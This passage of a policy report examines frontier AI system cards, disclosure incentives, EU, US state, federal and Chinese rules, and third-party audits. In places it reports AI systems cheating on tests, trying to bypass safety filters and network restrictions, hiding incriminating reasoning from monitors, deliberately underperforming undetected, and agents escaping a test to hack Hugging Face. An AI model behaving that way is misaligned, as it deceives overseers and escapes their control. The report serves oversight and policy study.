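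METR also discloses that it worked without pay, and that Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. OpenAI had more control over METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the text (METR, 2026). In return, METR saw more, including the model's unedited reasoning and a version that OpenAI called "railfree". In the approved text, METR still reported detecting more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. OpenAI therefore approved at least one embarrassing finding, but readers cannot know whether it removed others.

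### What a reader cannot check

Some of the claims are hard to test even with a paid account. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity requests from Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. A foreign agency that bought access and ran its own cyber tests might therefore measure the wrong model. The safeguard makes sense, but it removes one of the few sources of evidence independent of the developer. Anthropic plans to widen access for verified security professionals, and government testers would need similar access.

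Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, makes a related complaint about the Opus 5.5 launch page, which compares the new model with Anthropic's previous one using Anthropic's own numbers for both. Maier argues, without accusing Anthropic of dishonesty, that nobody outside the company can check the comparison because Anthropic decides what its customers can observe.

Readers also cannot see which tests a developer ran but did not report. Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 equals or beats the earlier models on all the cyber evaluations "we report in this system card", a claim that covers only the reported tests. Under the policy in Anthropic's July card, the company may skip expensive studies for models that do not advance the frontier. These include uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. The company may also discuss a threshold in less detail if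 the matching safeguards are already in place. Both rules save work, but they make the reports less detailed as a model's abilities become routine.

A small percentage can still mean many incidents. During internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic caught the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or more rarely trying to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (the model's individual outputs). If the company monitored 100 million completions, up to 10,000 could have involved such an attempt. A government would want the count and a description of the worst cases.

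A developer's verdict sometimes depends on impressions that no outsider can reproduce. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the July card, thezvi complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests are "fully saturated", meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them, and that the company is "going on vibes". This is harsh, since Anthropic also tracks a capability index and its own pace of research. But once a test is saturated, the verdict depends more on the staff's opinion, which an outsider can do little except trust.

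### OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 19 days before Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability in its safety framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Before the launch, OpenAI announced that it would initially limit the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers.

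This is a clearer warning than anything in the summary for Opus 5.5, which compares the model's cyber skills with those of earlier Claude models but does not state whether it reached a cyber threshold. Each company used its own tests and definitions, and the summaries give no common score, so a foreign government cannot use them to determine whether Astra is more dangerous than Opus 5.5, or by how much.

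OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. This evidence is somewhat weakened by a later item in the overview, which reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before acting. OpenAI relies partly on reading that reasoning to monitor its models. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could also deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade, but fewer flags could in principle mean either that Astra behaves better or that it is harder to catch.

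Developers can change a published card after release. According to the change log of Astra's card, OpenAI (2026) added a note on 22 September about revised alignment tests, with new results in an appendix. A week later, it added an appendix on a new kind of always-on agent built on Astra. These updates are welcome because products change, and the log makes them easy to find, but a government that filed the card on launch day would have an outdated document within three weeks.

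### An early reporting scheme

System cards existed before anyone had worked out who should receive which information. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed dividing this information among three groups: governments, other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, and two co-authors were employees there, which may help explain the paper's attention to commercial secrets.

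| Information | Examples | Recipients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development and deployment | Computing power, data, training methods, current and planned training runs, uses | Governments only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities | Governments, participating developers and independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, staff screening, and cases where procedures failed | Governments, participating developers and independent experts |

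Near misses matter because the existing public databases recorded harms that had already happened. For biology, only the government would see a full list of the biological data used in training, while the experts and other developers would see whether the model could, for instance, explain how to obtain a dangerous pathogen. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap, since a new alignment technique, for example, is both a safeguard and a commercial asset.

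Only developers that contributed reports would receive them. The versions sent to competitors and experts could omit the developer's name to protect its reputation, though readers might identify the developer from the tests. Companies could also pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages as they reported in good faith. For reporting required by law, Kolt and colleagues suggested shielding companies from liability for what they disclosed and punishing deliberate or negligent misreporting, which approved auditors would help detect. They left open when reports should be due, which is a large gap for anyone who wants early warning.

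Developers have since adopted much of the content. The Anthropic and OpenAI cards report test results, safeguards and known failures, and Anthropic's July card includes incidents from internal use. The form differs, however, because the cards are public. A company that publishes nothing can still read its competitors' findings, so it has no incentive to contribute. Access to confidential information, such as advance details of training runs, depends on each country's laws and agreements, and a foreign government usually receives only what is public.

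### Why silence is not always a confession

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that companies would disclose even without a law requiring it. If buyers know that a seller could prove its product's quality, they will assume the worst of a seller who says nothing, so every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose.

Suppose that developers know their models' risk scores, which are spread evenly from 0 (safe) to 10 (very dangerous), and that each can prove its score at no cost. At first, the public assumes that a silent developer has the average score, 5, so every developer with a score below 5 gains by disclosing. Once they do, the remaining scores lie between 5 and 10, and the public assumes 7.5. Developers with scores between 5 and 7.5 then disclose as well, and the assumed score rises to 8.75, then to about 9.4. This continues until only a developer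 with a score of 10 has nothing to gain from disclosure.

The result changes if disclosure is costly. Kolt and colleagues list the likely costs, including lost trade secrets, a damaged reputation and greater legal liability. Suppose they are worth 3 points to every developer. If all those above some score t stay silent, the public reads silence as the average of t and 10. The developer at exactly t is indifferent when

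t + 3 = (t + 10)/2

which gives t = 4. Developers below 4 disclose, and the riskiest 60% stay silent. The public correctly reads silence as 7 on average but cannot tell a developer at 4.5 from one at 10. With a cost of 5 points or more, nobody discloses.

The argument also fails if some developers have not run the tests. Suppose half of them have no score to report, and the public cannot tell which half. The public then treats silence as a score of about 5.9, and developers with higher scores can hide among those that never tested. A developer that expects a bad result may even prefer not to test, which strengthens the concern that compulsory reporting discourages testing.

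Finally, the claim has to be provable. If any developer can claim a score of 2 without being contradicted, readers learn nothing from the claim. Mandatory disclosure doesn't solve this by itself, since a company can file a false report as easily as it can publish one. There also have to be penalties for false reports and someone able to check them.

Developers do publish bad news, as OpenAI did about Astra's monitorability. One likely reason is that once a company has reported a measure for several models, readers notice if it disappears. A regulator can use this pressure with little effort by requiring each report to cover a fixed list of items and to mark any untested item "not tested". The company is then responsible for what it states about every item, including those it did not test.

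### How complete the disclosures are

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores developers on 100 indicators of openness, suggests that most developers leave out a lot and that silence does not always hurt them. Wan, Klyman and colleagues reported in the 2025 edition that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people used the models after release.

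The fall in the average score exaggerates the change in developers' behaviour, because the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Much of the index has little to do with catastrophic risk, and it rewards developers for publishing information whether or not it is correct. The range of scores, from 14 to IBM's 95, is more informative than the average because it shows that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business, though IBM does not compete at the frontier and may have fewer secrets to protect.

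Safety frameworks, on which system cards depend, also score poorly. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no capability threshold at which the company would pause development.

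These percentages measure a framework against the practice of older industries, so a low score does not prove that a company's models are unsafe. Several criteria may also be premature for AI, because nobody can yet estimate the probability of a catastrophe well. But without the missing limits, readers have no published number for judging whether a risk that Anthropic calls "low" in its cards is low enough.

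### What developers should keep confidential

Developers are justified in leaving some information out of their reports. Competitors could copy a description of training methods, and an attacker could use a list of the jailbreaks that still work. Even an explanation of why a model falls short of CB-2 could show a weapons programme which skills it still needs to recruit people for. Kolt and colleagues add that attackers could intercept confidential reports and officials could misuse them.

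Developers can also use these grounds to hide embarrassing findings, because outside readers can't tell why something was redacted. Legitimate redactions can make bad findings harder to spot, just as the invented developers that had run no tests made those with bad scores harder to spot. Anthropic's August Risk Report includes a section on the scope of its redactions, and its headings refer to one model only as "Model 2". METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which was valuable because readers at least learned how much they were missing.

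It would be sensible for developers to publish whether the model reached each threshold, the test conditions, the number of attempts, serious incidents and any change since the last report, because none of this helps an attacker much. They would give governments the full results and training details in confidence. Instructions, working exploits and the exact weaknesses of safeguards would go only to the agency that needs them. Kolt and colleagues, for example, suggest sending cyber findings to a cyber agency and biological findings to a biosecurity agency.

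The developer could state the category of each item it withholds from the public and the reason for withholding it, and someone who had seen the full version could state whether the omission changes the conclusion. This takes little effort and would especially help other countries. Kolt and colleagues want governments that receive sensitive reports to have strong information security, technical expertise, legal powers and independence. Many governments lack at least one of these and would have to rely on the public version for some time.

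## What do laws now require developers to disclose or have audited?

By early December 2026, laws in the European Union and California required frontier developers to publish some safety information and to send some to the authorities confidentially. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027. Only the Illinois law requires an outside audit, starting in 2028.

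| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must comply | Providers of general-purpose models, with the strictest duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | As in California | As in California |
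| What they publish | A summary of the training content; under the Code, sometimes summaries of safety documents | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
| What government gets in confidence | Technical documents on request; under the Code, the safety framework and a report on each model | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | As in California | As in California |
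| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Outside audit | None, but the Code often calls for outside evaluators | None | None | Every year |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
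| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |

An operation is one elementary calculation, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models. Lawmakers base thresholds on computing power because a developer can estimate it before training starts, although a dangerous model can fall below the threshold.

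Lawyers' accounts of the New York law differ. The law firm Skadden, in a comparison on the legal site Mondaq, says the New York law has an additional threshold of $100 million in computing costs and defines a catastrophe as harm to 100 people, compared with 50 in the other two states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois Act closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of New York's amended law. Skadden's figures match the bill New York's legislature passed in 2025, before the amendment, so the table follows Davis Wright Tremaine.

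### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model meets this condition, or after the provider learns that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. None of the three state laws requires notice of a planned training run, although such notice is some of the earliest warning a government could get.

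Article 55 requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and test the model, including with deliberate attacks. The testing requirement partly answers Mulani and Whittlestone's worry that compulsory reporting discourages testing.

The details are in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. When signatories release a model, they send the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, a report on the model's risks and safeguards. They also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception lets a company release a model that no outsider has tested, though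 it is understandable while evaluators are scarce.

Under Article 92, the Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. California's and New York's frontier laws don't give those states this power. The EU's maximum fines are also much larger. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

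### California and New York

SB 53 made mandatory much of what developers were already doing voluntarily. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, which matters because a system card may not appear until release. New York's law is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. In both states, nearly everything the government learns still comes from the developer. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this reliance on developers' own documents with the independent verification that Illinois added.

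Technology companies object that separate state rules will conflict. The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

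The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, but these cover many subjects besides frontier models. The three frontier laws share most of their definitions, and a company can meet both incident deadlines by reporting everywhere within 72 hours. The conflict is modest so far for frontier developers, though it could grow if each state wrote its own tests.

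The White House opposed Utah's HB 286 even though the bill followed the common pattern. It used the same 10²⁶ threshold and would have required a public safety plan and incident reports within 15 days. After a state House committee approved the bill without dissent, the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to Utah's Senate majority leader. The bill then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

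### What counts as an incident

A short reporting deadline achieves little if the definition of an incident is narrow. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to report loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), only if the incident caused death or bodily injury. California's definition is essentially the same.

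The Illinois definition has two other parts. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

If nobody was hurt, a developer could argue that a break-in like the one at Medicare falls outside this definition. A developer could argue the same about the attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, has a similar gap because it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu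 Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began in such a test.

Illinois officials may pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The Act does not list foreign governments, so a warning to one would probably have to go through the federal government.

### The Illinois audit

A large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Section 10 covers the safety framework, the transparency reports and the summaries of risks from internal use. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

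Incident reporting is in section 15, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported its incidents. This may be an oversight, because section 17 lets companies comply with an equivalent federal law instead, and audits under that law are expected to cover incident reporting.

The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10
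- any material deviations, the reasons for them and how to improve
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have the authority they need
- the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor signs the report to certify its results, but does not certify that any model is safe. The framework must address ten topics, including capability thresholds, outside assessors and internal use. The Act sets no minimum standard for any of them, so the developer writes much of the standard that the auditor applies.

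In the Heron example, an auditor could certify that the company followed its framework even if better tools would have put the score above the threshold, unless the framework required the company to use them. This kind of audit can catch a company breaking its own rules, but it is much less useful when those rules are weak. The low scores that Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave to published frameworks suggest that many are weak.

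The Act sets few conditions on who may be the auditor. The firm must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It needs no licence, registration or state approval. It must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but hardly any exist yet for frontier AI. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, though the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

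The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or to run tests on the model. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a developer could just as well provide only documents.

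Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. State officials may ask to see the report, but the developer can redact that version too, to protect trade secrets or security. It must describe each redaction in its published documents and give a reason, as far as security allows. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who sees the full evidence. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first public reports could appear in late 2028 or even 2029.

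Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* notes that the audit remained contentious among some industry groups. An audit takes staff time, and large developers must also share the cost of running the Act, but the audit requirement applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost the smallest of them about 1% of revenue. The Act also lets a developer use a system card as its transparency report. The penalty for skipping the audit is at most $1 million the first time, so in this example a company would save money by skipping the audit and paying the penalty.

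### California's rules for auditors

California has regulated AI auditors without requiring audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026, which a legal briefing on Mondaq describes as the first American framework for AI auditors.

AB 1405 covers audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, only registered auditors may conduct these audits in California. An auditor may not review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. It must keep its reports and evidence for at least ten years. Each report must describe the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The registration rules seem to concern audits under California law, so a San Francisco developer might not need a registered auditor for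 an audit under Illinois law.

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of audits. An auditor can become an "independent verification organization" (IVO) by showing the state that its expertise and methods are adequate. A company has some reason to hire one, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case if the company is sued over harm from its model. Judges will have to decide how much protection this gives. If it gives a lot, companies may look for the easiest audit that qualifies.

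On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The state must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. The Mondaq briefing gives two different dates for the auditor register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. In the order, Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing verifiers inside frontier companies, checking the companies' safety documents, shutting down dangerous models and reporting loss of control.

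### What California's experts recommended

The state's Government Operations Agency produced the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with emergency officials and four outside experts. Newsom presented the plan in Washington on 18 November. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that the plan would expand disclosure to cover loss of control, as in the Hugging Face attack. This would close the gap left by SB 53's injury condition.

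California would set baseline standards, and licensed verifiers would turn them into tests. Verifiers would assess models continuously, have sufficient access to them, and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a repost of an Anadolu Agency story. The plan goes well beyond the Illinois Act on each of these points.

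CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists other proposals:

- the state would consider assigning auditors to companies
- developers would report critical incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days
- developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development
- the state could limit the use of AI to design AI.

The figures on automation could be especially useful for horizon scanning. Outsiders now depend on estimates such as METR's of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than acceleration, and cloud records could confirm the figures. The measure would still be imperfect, because a company can devote a lot of computing power to automation and get little from it.

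The plan would also let officials halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

None of this has legal force yet. California's legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January.

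### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed proposal in the U.S. Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would create two tiers of outside checking for developers that exceed both thresholds over the previous three years.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
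| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Annual audit of compliance with its own framework | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |
| What the check asks | Did the company follow its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |

The spending test would cover a developer that had invested billions but was still earning little, whereas the $500 million revenue test in the state laws would not.

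The verifier would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not soften the report before officials saw it. The verifier would have access to staff and systems as well as documents, and would have to disclose any material limits on that access. Officials could order an extra assessment to check an earlier finding.

Verifiers would judge whether safeguards keep a model's catastrophic risk below its anticipated benefits, weighing the probability and size of both. This standard is very permissive if applied literally. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits would pass even with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, since the expected loss is $10 billion. Nobody can estimate such a probability well, so the verdict would depend heavily on the verifier's judgement.

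If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have up to 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The bill also defines a critical incident more broadly than Illinois does. It includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt.

The bill would forbid a large developer to build or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, and Illinois has a similar rule from January 2027. These statements contain little more than the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither text lets officials reject one because a model looks dangerous. An opponent could still call these rules and the emergency power licensing in disguise. The emergency power is closer to licensing, but a developer needs no permission in advance, and the Secretary must explain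 in writing why the danger is imminent. Companies might still start clearing their plans with officials informally to avoid an order.

Supporters answer the complaint about burdens by pointing to the thresholds. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin stresses that the bill applies to only a handful of companies and not to start-ups.

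The main dispute is over state law. Section 9(b) of the introduced text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Depending on how courts read "new", this could block stronger audit laws of the kind California is considering. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would override only weaker state laws, but by 29 November she had not published the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

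In early September the introduced bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects bipartisan support for frontier safety rules but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

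### Voluntary review and the White House Accord

The federal government reviews some models, but only by agreement with the developer. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements give officials their own early test results, but they don't require developers to delay a release until testing is finished or require the government to publish its findings.

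On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. It may still matter if the companies hire auditors before Illinois requires them to, because the auditors who carry out the Illinois audits would then have some experience.

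Developers' public claims about safety can have legal consequences even without an audit law. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it "misled and endangered the public" by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claim.

### China

China requires more before release than the American states do, but mostly for different risks. Under Article 17 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities if their services could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

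TC260-003, an official technical document from February 2024, explains how to do the assessment. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. It samples at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider can run the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. A national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025.

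In practice, filing is close to licensing. The regulator publishes lists of services that have completed filing, and applications built on those services must display the filing number of the model they use. Officials can also demand explanations of training data and algorithms.

Even so, the Chinese government learns little from the assessment about whether a model could plan a cyberattack or evade human control. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a model used only internally needs no filing under these rules. If a Chinese service is on the list, a foreign government can conclude that the service passed a content test, but it should not treat the filing as equivalent to a safety framework or an audit.

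### Whistleblowers

Laws against false reports work better when they also protect employees who speak up, because an employee can often contradict a false report even when nobody outside the company can. Illinois bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Proving that a statement was unreasonable would often require internal emails or test logs, and an employee may be the only person who knows that they exist.

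The Illinois Act bars developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, for reporting concerns. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Employees may report to the state, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and brief directors and officers on reports every quarter. Any director or officer accused in a report must be excluded from the briefing on it.

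The new Act's whistleblower protection has gaps. An engineer who happens to find a falsified test may not be a "covered employee", although the state's older Whistleblower Act still applies. The new Act's penalties do not cover retaliation, and it gives individuals no right to sue, so a fired employee would probably have to rely on the older law. California's experts want to extend that state's protections to contractors and former employees. This would help because companies often use contractors for testing, and people may speak more freely after they leave. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches.

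The Illinois list of recipients for protected disclosures also omits the outside auditor. A safety researcher who tells the auditor that the company hid a bad result has no express protection under the new Act, even though the auditor may be best placed to check the claim.

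## How does a third-party audit work?

The Illinois Act requires an annual audit but leaves most of the method to the auditor. An "audit" can mean testing a model, checking whether a company follows its safety framework, or assessing a whole company, and each supports different conclusions.

| Work | Question | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model test | What can this model do, and do its safeguards hold? | How the model performed under stated conditions | Whether the company has riskier models elsewhere |
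| Compliance review | Does the company follow its own safety framework? | Whether staff took the promised steps | Whether the framework is strict enough |
| Organisational assessment | How well does the company control risk across all its models, hardware and decisions? | Weaknesses that no single test would reveal | That nobody is hiding anything, except perhaps in the most demanding audits |

Most third-party work so far has been model testing. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for organisations that do this testing, has published a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that AEF-1 covers access to AI systems, data and documents but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

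*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how to check whether a company keeps the promises in its safety framework. A careful reviewer first turns each promise into specific controls. If the company promises stronger safeguards above a capability threshold, the reviewer might check that someone compared the model's test score with the threshold before release, that a named executive approved the decision, and that the safeguards were running on launch day.

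These reviews vary widely in depth. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place. In the comprehensive version, the firm brings in domain experts, interviews staff and examines internal reports, monitoring systems and code. Both are compliance reviews, but only the comprehensive one would reliably catch a company whose practices don't match its documents.

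An auditor can also draw a wrong conclusion about a whole company from a correct finding about one part of it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. An auditor might examine the main public model while a customer uses a version with weaker safeguards. The company might change a filter after the test. Two components that are safe separately might be dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might carry out the same task in small steps when used as an agent. The public product might be secure while thieves could copy the model's weights from a poorly protected server. To avoid such errors, an organisational assessment covers the company's models, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions.

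### One claim from scope to publication

Suppose Heron's developer claims, "Our safeguards block requests to write attacks on power-station software." The claim is vague, so an auditor would begin with its scope. "Our safeguards" could mean only the filter on the public chatbot, or it could include the versions that businesses and the company's own staff use. The auditor also has to decide what sort of attacker to consider, since a filter that stops a curious teenager may not stop a skilled team with a month to work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope during the work, because a narrow scope can let a company meet the wording of its promise without meeting its intent.

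Next, the auditor needs a standard. The developer's framework may not define "block" with a number, so the auditor proposes one: fewer than 1 in 100 attempts may produce useful help. The auditor should fix this limit before the tests, because otherwise they may be tempted to choose one that the results happen to meet.

The auditor then asks for access to the product as customers use it, to a version with the safeguards switched off, and to company records. The auditor needs the unprotected version to check whether Heron can write such attacks at all. If it can't, a clean result on the customer version is no evidence that the safeguards work, and they might fail as soon as the developer releases a more capable model. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

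The auditor first examines the records, which include the developer's own test results, reports of earlier failures and a history of changes to the filter. The auditor checks that the developer tested the same configuration it now sells.

In the testing stage, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests and adds new ones. Skilled testers also try to get around the system's safety filter, adapting to how it responds. The developer should not see or keep the new tests, because it could train the next model on them. The auditor can also hide distinctive markers in the test data and later check whether a model has learned them.

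Interviews can reveal what the auditor did not know to ask for. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none. At Heron's developer, an engineer mentions that 20 security firms use a version without the filter, a fact missing from the documents the auditor received.

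The developer then reads a draft of the report and replies. It may correct factual errors and add evidence, but it should not rewrite the conclusions. In this case, the developer explains that it checks the identity of the 20 firms and monitors their use. The auditor includes this explanation in the report and notes that nobody has tested the monitoring.

A good conclusion would be narrow: "In October we made 300 attempts against the public version, and none produced useful help. Twenty customers have a version without this filter, which we did not test." The report should also explain the auditor's reasoning, list what the audit left out and state when the finding expires, for instance when the developer changes the filter. Readers would wrongly apply a more quotable conclusion, such as "The safeguards work", to all of Heron's users.

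Finally, the board and sometimes a regulator receive the full report, while the public gets a summary that the auditor certifies as fair. The full report will matter only if someone with power over the company reads it and acts. Homewood and colleagues list the company's options after a bad finding, from carrying on as before to delaying a release until it complies. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, who runs an AI governance programme in Washington, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

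### How much 300 clean trials prove

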